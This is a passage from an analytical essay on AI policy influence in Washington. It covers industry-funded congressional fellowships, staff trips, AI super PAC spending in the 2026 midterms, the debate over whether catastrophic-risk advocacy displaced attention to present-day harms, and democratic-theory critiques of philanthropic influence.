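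The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July he told Sudip Parikh, the association's chief executive, that if the association kept to its usual timetable, it would have no AI specialists in Congress for another year. Parikh agreed, and Mundie wrote to friends who ran the companies. He said he had acted on his own initiative. Google and OpenAI had never given to the association.

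The association said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where the fellow worked. Open Philanthropy had said much the same about Horizon two months earlier. Accepting this defence from one and rejecting it from the other would be odd, though the companies' interest is easier to identify, since an AI law could cost Nvidia a lot of money and Open Philanthropy earns nothing either way. Tim Stretton of POGO compared the companies' arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. It fits the House manual's warning about the drug company's scientist more closely than Horizon does, although these six fellows all worked in the Senate, which has its own rules.

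The company-backed programme was slightly larger, with six fellows compared with the four Horizon fellows in Congress on Politico's October list, not counting the biosecurity specialist and the one the Commerce Committee had already hired. The companies' financial contribution looks smaller, since they paid 35 percent of the cost of the six fellows, or roughly the cost of two. The programme was also temporary, and its fellows were due to leave at the end of August 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The association's ordinary programme, which placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies that year, took no money from the five companies.

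The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation placed two technology fellows, one "presented by" Google and the other "presented by" Facebook, with two House Democrats. Both companies said they had no role in choosing or placing the fellows. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the arrangement was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. He thought better of TechCongress and the association's fellowships in general, which he called a valuable stopgap.

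This partly supports the argument that companies will supply the expertise if philanthropists don't. Companies were willing to pay, but so far they have paid alongside Horizon, which doesn't show that they would have paid for more fellows without it. The founder of TechCongress gave Bordelon a better example. As a congressional aide working on a cybersecurity bill, he could find nobody in Congress to answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company. That made him "deeply uncomfortable", and he started TechCongress as a result. It began with money from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and later stopped taking corporate money.

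### Staff trips

Companies can also invite congressional staff to visit them. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of a technology trade group, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies (Shaw 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). They included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, whom Shaw names as co-chairs of the Democrats' AI task force.

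Four days after the aides got home, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft AI law. It would require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. The trade group, which wants Congress to override state laws, praised the draft. But the draft is 269 pages long, so it must have been nearly finished before the trip. Like a Horizon fellow's presence in Senator Banks's office, Shaw's timeline proves only that people with an interest in the policy had access at a useful moment.

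A political fundraising firm set up another group, the Innovative Future Collective, in December 2024. The group has since taken House and Senate aides to AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, and the aides stayed at a five-star hotel in London. Twelve of its 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies, according to *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026).

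A trip is much shorter than a fellowship, and the aides return to the same boss and salary. But a fellow answers to the senator all year, while the hosts of a trip spend three days making their own case to aides who may have no technical training. Disclosure is better for trips. Moore learned of them from travel reports that both chambers require, whereas the House does not seem to keep a comparable record of who pays its fellows.

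### Election money

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support. A third set of groups, which *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls AI populists, wants to make the industry's money a political liability for candidates who take it. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund these groups.

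Counts of this money give very different impressions. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts for the midterms at over $180 million. Gage counts $72.3 million of spending, of which $27.9 million came from the side that favours light regulation and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups.

The two figures differ first because one counts money given and the other counts money spent on races for Congress. A group can save a gift, or spend it on staff and on advertising that doesn't mention a candidate. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

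The other reason is how Anthropic is counted. The Campaign Legal Center counts it as part of the industry, which it is. Gage counts the network Anthropic supports on the safety side, which also makes sense because that network campaigns for stricter rules. The next table shows how the comparison changes when Anthropic's money is moved from one side to the other.

| What is counted | Industry or light regulation | Safety and populist groups |
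|---|---|---|
| Money given by late September, with Anthropic as industry | Over $180 million | No figure |
| The same, with Anthropic's gifts moved | Over $140 million | $40 million from Anthropic alone |
| Money spent on federal races by 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| The same, with Public First's spending on one candidate moved | $42.9 million | $29.4 million |

The second row assumes that the Campaign Legal Center counted all $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First's nonprofit arm. The last row moves only the roughly $15 million that Public First spent to help Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law. That is enough to reverse the balance, and moving the rest of Public First's spending would widen the gap.

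*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred its $40 million gift from going towards elections, so that money shouldn't have paid for any of this campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million separately. The restriction may matter less than it sounds, because a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs leaves more of its unrestricted money for politics. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, an early post about the race, noted that nobody had yet disclosed who was paying for the first $3.48 million of Public First's election spending.

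The figure of $27.9 million for the industry side's spending on candidates may well be too low. If Leading the Future had $100 million and kept $20 million, it paid out about $80 million, nearly three times that figure. Some of the $100 million may never have arrived, since Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. But the Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If much of that money paid for campaigning, the two sides' spending was closer than the filings suggest, or the industry spent more.

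Spending is hard to determine even for a single race. Leading the Future's network backed Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. Gage gives its spending on her as $3.2 million according to federal records and $4.8 million according to press reports.

### Who keeps the count

Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Readers might reasonably worry about a grantee compiling these figures, but the figures undercut the claim that the funder's allies are outspent. The underlying data come from the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can check them. Transformer does choose which committees to include, and its *About This Tracker* describes a curated set with known ties to the AI industry, covering federal elections only.

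A separate tracker run by the writer Molly White shows $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 seats. That is close enough to Gage's $72.3 million to suggest that Transformer hasn't missed any very large sums.

The other organizations that count this money also have interests. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal rules that allow unlimited election spending, so a large total helps its case. Public Citizen and Issue One want to limit corporate influence. POGO and the Intercept ask readers for donations, while Axios, Semafor and Bloomberg Government are commercial. These interests can affect which companies they include in the total and whether they count Anthropic on Meta's side or the opposing side, though they don't change what a company reported on a lobbying form.

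### Are safety advocates still outspent?

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Curi didn't say who had compiled the figure, but Gage's count a few weeks later was similar. A week after Curi's report, in October 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was talking about both lobbying and campaigns, and he had a point about lobbying, but by then the claim was wrong about the elections.

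The light-regulation side was ahead earlier in the campaign. When AI super PACs had spent only $11.71 million, it accounted for $8.15 million and the safety side for $3.56 million, according to an earlier version of Transformer's tracker. The balance then shifted, partly because of a single primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First outspent it with $15 million. Some donors gave because of the industry's money. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he feared it would frighten politicians into silence.

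So the claim that safety advocates are outspent still holds for lobbying and probably for money given, if Anthropic's gifts count as safety money. It fails for recorded spending on the 2026 races. It also leaves out how rich the safety side's backers have become. A campaign backed by a company that was already valued at close to $1 trillion in September isn't poor, even if its rivals have more companies behind them.

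Little of this bears directly on Open Philanthropy. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups, but Gage doesn't list it among the donors behind any of the election networks. The charge against the fellowships began with Moskovitz's money, but by 2026 the most visible political money on the safety side came from other donors.

### Spending more and losing

In 2024 Bordelon reported in Politico that industry lobbyists were gaining the upper hand in Washington. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict rules would let China take America's lead. Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Obernolte,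 who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, called licensing "the wrong path".

By then Open Philanthropy had already made nearly all of the $140 million in grants. On the critic's assumptions in the earlier calculation, it had outspent the industry's hired lobbyists and was still losing the argument over licensing. On the defender's assumptions, the industry had spent far more and, unsurprisingly, was winning. The episode is therefore awkward mainly for people who count every think tank grant as bought influence, because they have to explain why so much money had so little effect. Money may not have decided the matter, since Lieu's question was fair and a safety advocate with a good answer might have kept his support without any spending.

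Obernolte's 2026 draft combined compulsory safety audits, which the safety side could welcome, with the limits on state laws that the industry wanted. It did not require licences.

Big spenders fared worse in the elections. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Public First's candidate Bores lost his primary although his supporters had outspent his opponents, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First's Democrats won in November, but most of its Republicans lost. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, seemingly the best result of any group, but most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped fund Leading the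 Future, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These comparisons can correct claims about scale. Industry does have many more lobbyists, and a think tank grant isn't a lobbying fee. But the comparisons don't show whether either kind of money belongs in a senator's office. In late 2023, Senator Heinrich had one AI fellow from Horizon and another whose programme took money from Google and OpenAI. A constituent who objected to both arrangements would have no reason to change her mind if she learned which cost less.

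## Did attention to catastrophic risk push other AI harms aside?

A senator's office has limited time for AI, whoever pays its fellows. In 2023, critics feared that time spent on human extinction would leave less for biased hiring software, privacy and copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that people sensed they would get "one shot" before Congress stopped paying attention. On that view, people who reach Congress first with talk of catastrophe can keep privacy rules off the agenda just by using up the time, without arguing against them.

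Deborah Raji also worried about organisation. In late September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was badly outmatched by a network she called "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology".

Representative Ted Lieu, who had heard directly from people warning that AI could cause extinction, told Politico in late 2023 that he thought they were sincere, but that very few of them had asked him for rules on biased facial recognition. He thought they should talk about such problems too.

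RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects, and CSET pointed to its researchers' work on real-world harms. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an ally of the effective altruists, agreed that Washington should work on both. But he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI, so at least one ally wanted Congress to spend less time on them.

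*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument step by step and finds it largely unsupported. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks. The paper's main objection is that attention isn't a fixed quantity, so worry about one danger of AI can draw people towards the others. That is possible, but a committee's time is much closer to fixed than the public's interest is.

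Advocates focused on catastrophic risk could have reduced attention to other AI harms by taking up legislators' time, drawing researchers away with grants, or making critics of a large funder afraid to speak. The claim about legislators' time is the easiest to test because orders and laws are public record.

### Time in Washington

Executive Order 14110 was the largest federal measure on AI in this period, and RAND had advised on its safety section. If catastrophic risk had come to dominate policy, that should be visible in the order. Public Citizen's *EO on AI* counts 112 tasks in the order and lists them by subject. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) divides the order into 150 requirements and, for some sections, gives the share that had deadlines.

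| Subject | Tasks, from Public Citizen's list | Share with a deadline, from Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 28 | 90% |
| Government's own use of AI, including hiring | 26 | No figure |
| Innovation and competition | 18 | No figure |
| Equity and civil rights | 12 | 64% |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 10 | No figure |
| Leadership abroad | 7 | No figure |
| Workers | 5 | 50% |
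| Privacy | 5 | 50% |
| White House AI Council | 1 | No figure |

The sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy contain 32 tasks in total, compared with 28 in the safety and security section. Thirteen of those 28 aren't about catastrophe. They deal with labelling AI-made content, reviewing federal data, or protecting banks, infrastructure and government computers. The other 15 are mostly about testing powerful models, tracking who trains them and preventing biological weapons.

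But a task can be anything from a meeting to a binding rule. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, but on discrimination it told the Justice Department to convene a meeting of civil rights officials and the housing department to issue guidance. The safety tasks also had firmer deadlines, and Stanford HAI had found that under earlier AI orders, agencies carried out considerably more of the tasks with deadlines than of those without.

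So a critic can fairly say that safety got the stronger provisions, but it's less clear that civil rights lost anything as a result. Biden could use the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers. Most new rights for workers or consumers would have needed a law from Congress, and removing the reporting rules wouldn't have produced one.

The balance shifted further after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Brightmine's *Trump's Executive Orders*, a guide for employers, records that agencies removed material including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on AI and hiring discrimination. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced AI, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, classes as a safety measure. Safety policy has returned while civil rights policy is still missing, which looks like what the critics predicted, but distraction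 by effective altruists is hardly needed to explain it. The administration had scrapped Biden's safety rules too, and it has its own political reasons for opposing civil rights measures of this kind.

Congress also discussed present-day harms. Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums in the autumn of 2023. One was on "doomsday scenarios", and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Raji herself attended the first.

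Congress has not legislated on extinction risk either. It has passed neither the licensing plan nor a broad law against discrimination by AI. Its clearest law on an AI harm is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The act came a year and a half after Venkatasubramanian's warning, so Congress's attention to AI lasted longer than he feared.

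Bills on present-day harms were also failing before Horizon existed. Democrats first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies check automated decisions for bias, in 2019, but it didn't advance. In July 2022, when the fellowships had barely begun and ChatGPT was four months from release, a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the House floor. Something else was stopping these bills, and it probably continued to do so in 2023.

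States have passed much more, and they started with present-day harms. In 2024 Tennessee protected musicians' voices from AI imitation, Illinois restricted discriminatory uses of AI by employers, and Colorado passed a wider law on discrimination in automated decisions. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes the same month he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. California and New York passed laws on the largest models only in 2025. Colorado later postponed its law before it took effect, under pressure that came largely from business.

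This evidence cannot show whether a privacy bill went undrafted because an aide lacked the time. Still, if catastrophic risk had crowded out all other AI harms, one would expect more laws addressing it.

### What the public worries about

The experimental evidence about the public is better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone.

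In the February 2024 study, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the May study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons instead rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. In the June study, the largest, 4,800 Americans rated all three. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, in points on the rating scale.

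| What participants rated | February or May study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

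The headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but didn't consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause these harms than a catastrophe.

Only the −0.42 result supports the critics. It just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested (adjusted p-value of 0.051). The effect then disappeared in the larger June study, so it looks like chance. But the June study had no British participants, so its results can't show whether Britons had reacted differently.

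The result doesn't carry over easily to Congress. Survey respondents can give extinction and bias the same high rating, but a committee that uses a hearing for one has less time for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a legislator's choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Seeing five headlines is also much less exposure than having a fellow in the office for a year. Funders face an even clearer trade-off, because money they spend on one risk is no longer available for the other.

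Hoes worded this carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

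Talk of extinction may not be a good way to raise public concern about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they're right, groups that fear catastrophe have a practical reason to bring up present-day harms, at least when they need voters' support.

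### Grants and careers

Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants on extreme AI risks by 2023, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* by Campos and Schiff. The grants paid for courses, conferences, internships, academic research and new organisations. Campos and Schiff say the importance of this funding is hard to overstate, and that it let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

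Groups working on present-day harms had much less money than those working on catastrophic risk. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's harms to marginalised communities. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April for research on AI risks, more than twice the two Ford grants combined.

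A gap like that doesn't show that one cause crowded out the other. Moskovitz and Tuna probably wouldn't have spent their money on facial recognition even if they had never heard of AI risk. Ford's grants came just after the surge of publicity about extinction in the spring of 2023, and each was worth more per year than Ford's previous grant to the same group. Campos and Schiff credit the AI ethics movement with "unusual success" in getting policymakers' attention, since government documents on AI commonly have large sections on ethics.

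Funders can add money to AI research more easily than they can add people. A young researcher who could study either hiring software or biological weapons may choose the subject with more jobs, and the other field then loses a researcher. This is the most plausible version of the argument that grants for catastrophic risk pushed other AI harms aside, but I know of no measurements of this effect.

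The best anecdote comes from biosecurity. Nancy Connell, now at Rutgers University, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if other topics suffered. She said they did this explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the funder had never paid it to work on existential risks. This reply doesn't fully address her claim, because she had said "catastrophic", and a pandemic can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival. Still, this is one person's account of one centre, and it wasn't mainly about AI.

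Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, says he no longer calls his work "AI safety" because he thinks effective altruists have taken over the term. He still works on the same subject, but a congressional aide looking for an AI safety expert might be less likely to find him.

Open Philanthropy disputes that it narrows the field. Mike Levine said many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the focus on catastrophic risks was not "a dismissal of all other research".

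### Researchers who kept quiet

Bordelon told Schreckinger that doubters were reluctant to speak on the record, and his later reporting gives this some support. One researcher asked Politico for anonymity to avoid losing funding, and two others did so to avoid retaliation from groups linked to effective altruism that fund their organisations.

Their fear was probably real, since they had little else to gain from asking for anonymity. It is less clear whether the fear was justified. Politico doesn't seem to have found anyone who lost a grant for criticising Open Philanthropy, though such a person might not want to come forward either. Most of the critics who gave their names had university posts, including Raji, Venkatasubramanian and Connell. This is consistent with people at think tanks feeling less free to talk, but reporters also usually call professors for outside opinions.

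The evidence of self-censorship is only anecdotal. No one appears to have surveyed AI policy researchers about whether they have softened or dropped a criticism because of a funder. An anonymous survey would be inexpensive to run, and it should also cover funding from companies and rival foundations, because researchers may be just as careful about criticizing Google when it funds them.

### Money for present-day harms

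Large donors have since put more money into work on other AI harms. In November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced $200 million in philanthropic funding for responsible AI, according to Omidyar Network's *Biden Administration made two announcements on AI* (2023). The announcement came around the time of the British summit at Bletchley Park, which was mostly about catastrophic risk, so the summit also helped publicize its critics' priorities.

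In 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed Humanity AI and made a bigger commitment of $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent per year on average on extreme AI risks up to 2023. The MacArthur Foundation lists Humanity AI's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security, which includes driverless cars and automated credit decisions.

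The comparison somewhat overstates Humanity AI's funding relative to Open Philanthropy's. Humanity AI's members count grants from their own programmes, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that they need to fund only one of the five priorities. Some of the money may therefore go to arts or education projects that the foundations would have supported anyway. Open Philanthropy's spending was growing quickly, so its average understates what it gave later. The coalition's shared fund is much smaller than the headline figure. Almeida (2026), in *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*, reports that the fund's first grants, in May 2026, included $8 million for twelve organisations.

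Raji's complaint was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By then Open Philanthropy had spent years building think tanks and training staff, while her side was still organising briefings. New funding for work on other AI harms can't undo that head start, but it does weaken the claim that concern about catastrophe left such work without money.

### When the two agendas conflict

Hiday answers that analysts can study both kinds of risk at once, but this works only if the remedies are compatible. Swoboda and colleagues concede that sometimes the remedies aren't. Someone worried about current systems might want developers to focus on removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control.

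Licensing creates a sharper conflict between preventing a future disaster and avoiding present-day harm. Raji feared it would entrench a few companies. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather make institutions better at withstanding misuse and accidents.

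They had also criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, arguing that it stressed speculative dangers over real ones. But they don't seem to have written much about Open Philanthropy's grants, and their objection to licensing doesn't depend on who paid for the research behind it.

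## Can lawful and sincere influence still be undemocratic?

Some people have the reverse of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They might think that licensing is a good idea, that Moskovitz means well and that every fellow followed the rules, and still believe that a private donor shouldn't pay the people who advise senators. Three political theorists have made arguments that support this view, but they mostly had schools, charities and large foundations in mind, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a Senate fellow.

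### The case against well-meaning donors

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, drew on his book *Just Giving* for an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Citizens of a democracy should have an equal opportunity for political influence.
2. Large-scale giving is a use of power, because the donor directs private money towards public purposes.
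3. Voters can't remove a foundation, customers can't desert it, and the law requires it to disclose very little.
4. Taxpayers subsidise it, because donors can deduct their gifts.
5. A democracy therefore needs some positive reason to permit and encourage foundations.

The subsidy also favours the rich. In 2017 a donor in the 39 percent tax bracket who gave $1,000 to a food bank paid $610 after the tax deduction, while a donor in the 15 percent bracket paid $850. Reich would replace the deduction with an equal credit for everyone, though he accepts that the very rich would still have far more influence.

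Most of this argument fits a Senate fellow quite well. Constituents who dislike her influence can vote against the senator but not against Good Ventures. The tax point matters less, since she would have the same influence if her donor had taken no tax deduction.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) parodies Reich by turning his complaints on authors, who also wield lasting influence that nobody voted for. The parody is fair, because newspapers, churches and campaigners all try to change public policy without standing for election. A lack of accountability therefore can't be enough to condemn a foundation. The charge has to rest mostly on inequality, since many people can write an essay about AI but very few can pay for a senator's adviser. In Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, another critic argues that informal pressure can constrain people whom nobody elects, such as federal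 judges. Open Philanthropy hired more communications staff after the Politico series, which suggests that it felt some pressure, though this doesn't show that it changed its grants.

Emma Saunders-Hastings, who wrote *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, grants that donors often mean well and do a lot of good (interview, Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022). Her argument starts from how people treat one another, and its premise is that citizens should share control, as equals, over outcomes that affect them in common. A donor can take some of that control without corrupting anybody. For example, the Gates Foundation once offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched its priorities. The officials who accepted presumably wanted better schools, but a rich couple's preferences still shaped public education.

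A fellowship gives the donor less leverage than that. Horizon doesn't ask a senator to support anything in return, and a senator who ignores the fellow's advice can keep the fellow. But AI rules clearly affect people in common, and the donor has helped decide what kind of expert the senator consults.

Saunders-Hastings also worries about paternalism, by which she means influencing people for their own good in a way that treats their judgement as inferior. Giving a poor person soap instead of cash can express that attitude. Funding a fellow is somewhat similar, because the office gets an AI specialist rather than money to hire whomever it likes. However, the House bans private money for official work, so a donor couldn't give a House office cash instead. Saunders-Hastings also accepts gifts in kind when cash wouldn't buy what people need, such as vaccines in a country that is short of them.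 An office that asks for a fellow because it can't find an engineer seems closer to the vaccine case. The charge of paternalism would be stronger if the donors thought that voters couldn't judge AI's risks for themselves, but someone can fund a fellow without believing that.

In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, which introduces his book of almost the same name, Lechterman (2022) says that democracies should decide matters of basic justice collectively, so donors shouldn't control things like poverty relief, basic education or policing. He thinks donors may fund civil society, including advocacy groups, partly because those groups need money that the government doesn't control. But even there, he objects when rich people can turn their wealth into a much bigger say than everyone else.

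This would put think tanks and fellowships in different categories. CSET belongs to civil society, where Lechterman welcomes private giving but wants it to be more equal. A senator's staff is part of the state. Lechterman doesn't discuss legislative staff in his introduction, but if donors shouldn't run the police, it's hard to see why they should staff the body that writes the laws the police enforce. On this reading, Open Philanthropy's funding of fellowships is more troubling than its funding of think tanks, although it spent far more on think tanks.

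Lechterman would allow private help in an emergency, as long as it is temporary and helps the public institution take over. Zwetsloot's hope that fellowships like Horizon's will one day be "no longer necessary" fits the spirit of these conditions. But such programmes can last for decades. One of those whose records POGO checked has alumni going back to 1974.

In *Critical Dialogue*, where she and Lechterman review each other's books, Saunders-Hastings asks how just and democratic public institutions must be before they can claim a monopoly on essential goods. Congress's claim looks weak, since it closed its own technology office and then declined to pay for another. Lechterman replies that private bodies doing a government's job take on some of its democratic duties, such as giving the people affected a say and some oversight. By that standard, Horizon might have a duty to name its largest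 donors, and perhaps to allow some outside scrutiny of how it picks fellows.

### Help that changes nobody's mind

All three theorists assume that money brings influence, but they give no explanation of how a fellow could influence a senator who already has firm views and makes every decision. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers one.

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators who already agree with them. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with those allies, which would be a waste if their job were to buy votes or change minds. A legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, but progress on any of them takes work and she never has enough staff time. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply research, a draft amendment or a count of likely votes, which helps the legislator get further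 on something she already wanted to do.

How much further depends on the kind of help. A finished speech takes no work from the office, so an aide who would have written it can do other work. Help with an amendment is more like a matching grant, because the office has to put in its own time to benefit from it. Hall and Deardorff calculate the effect of each kind. Suppose an office gives a share *s* of its effort to AI, and an hour of work achieves as much on AI as on any other issue. An hour of help that takes no work from the office then adds *s* hours' worth of progress on AI. An hour of matching help adds *s* + σ(1 − *s*) hours' worth, where σ (sigma) measures how readily the legislator gives up progress on one issue for progress on another.

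For an invented office that spends a tenth of its time on AI, one hour of outside help would have these effects:

| Kind of help | Extra minutes on AI | Change in minutes on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Needs nothing from the office | 6 | +54 |
| Matching, legislator reluctant to switch (σ = 0.5) | 33 | +27 |
| Matching, legislator fairly willing (σ = 1) | 60 | 0 |
| Matching, legislator very willing (σ = 2) | 114 | −54 |

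The formulas are for small amounts of help, and a full-time fellow is a large amount for one office, so the numbers are only a guide. But a fellow looks more like matching help than like a finished speech, because somebody has to supervise her, and a senator has to introduce the bill and negotiate with colleagues. In the bottom row, the hour of free help draws almost another hour of the office's time away from housing, veterans or whatever else it would have worked on, even though nobody there has changed their mind about AI.

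Heinrich's office said that the senator decides policy, which could be true even if his fellow had a large effect on how much AI policy the office produced. Banks may have wanted export controls long before his fellow arrived, but without her he might have had time only for a letter. Looking for a senator who switched sides, or for a clause that matches a think tank's report, would miss both effects.

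Hall and Deardorff also interpret this help favorably. Members can't properly represent all their constituents on every issue, and free help lets them do more. But the extra work goes to causes whose supporters can afford to provide the help. "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised", they write, and the constituents who lose out probably never know, because no one knows which task the office would have done instead. Matt Yglesias, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), describes how the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig uses the theory. Politicians arrive in Washington with several passions and end up spending more time on the ones that people with money share.

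The theory is about lobbyists, who choose which legislators to help. Horizon says it doesn't steer fellows to particular offices. Still, fellows and offices choose each other, and a fellow who worries about AI will probably prefer a senator who does too.

### What defenders can answer

The most obvious defence is that senators choose and supervise their fellows, and voters can remove the senators. This does leave the final decision with the public. But Saunders-Hastings doesn't think approval by elected officials is enough when people affected by a donor's role object to it, particularly if the political system is not very democratic. In practice, voters also can't blame a senator for accepting a fellow they don't know about, so the defence works only if voters can easily find out who is paying the fellow.

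Reich himself supplies another defence. Companies need profits and politicians need results before the next election, whereas a foundation can spend decades on a problem that may never arrive, and can afford to fail. He calls this discovery. His model is Andrew Carnegie, who helped to create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed, usually 10 percent a year. The towns later took over the full cost. (In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich stresses that he is offering a standard for judging foundations, not a verdict on how well they do.)

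Open Philanthropy's early spending on AI fits this model very well. It paid to launch CSET in 2019, when few politicians were thinking about advanced AI. The fellowships fit less well. Reich wants a donor's project to audition for public support, judged by the public's representatives. A think tank can do this by publishing a proposal, but a fellow may work in the office judging that proposal. Congress also hasn't taken over the fellows' salaries the way towns took over the libraries, except when an office later hires a fellow.

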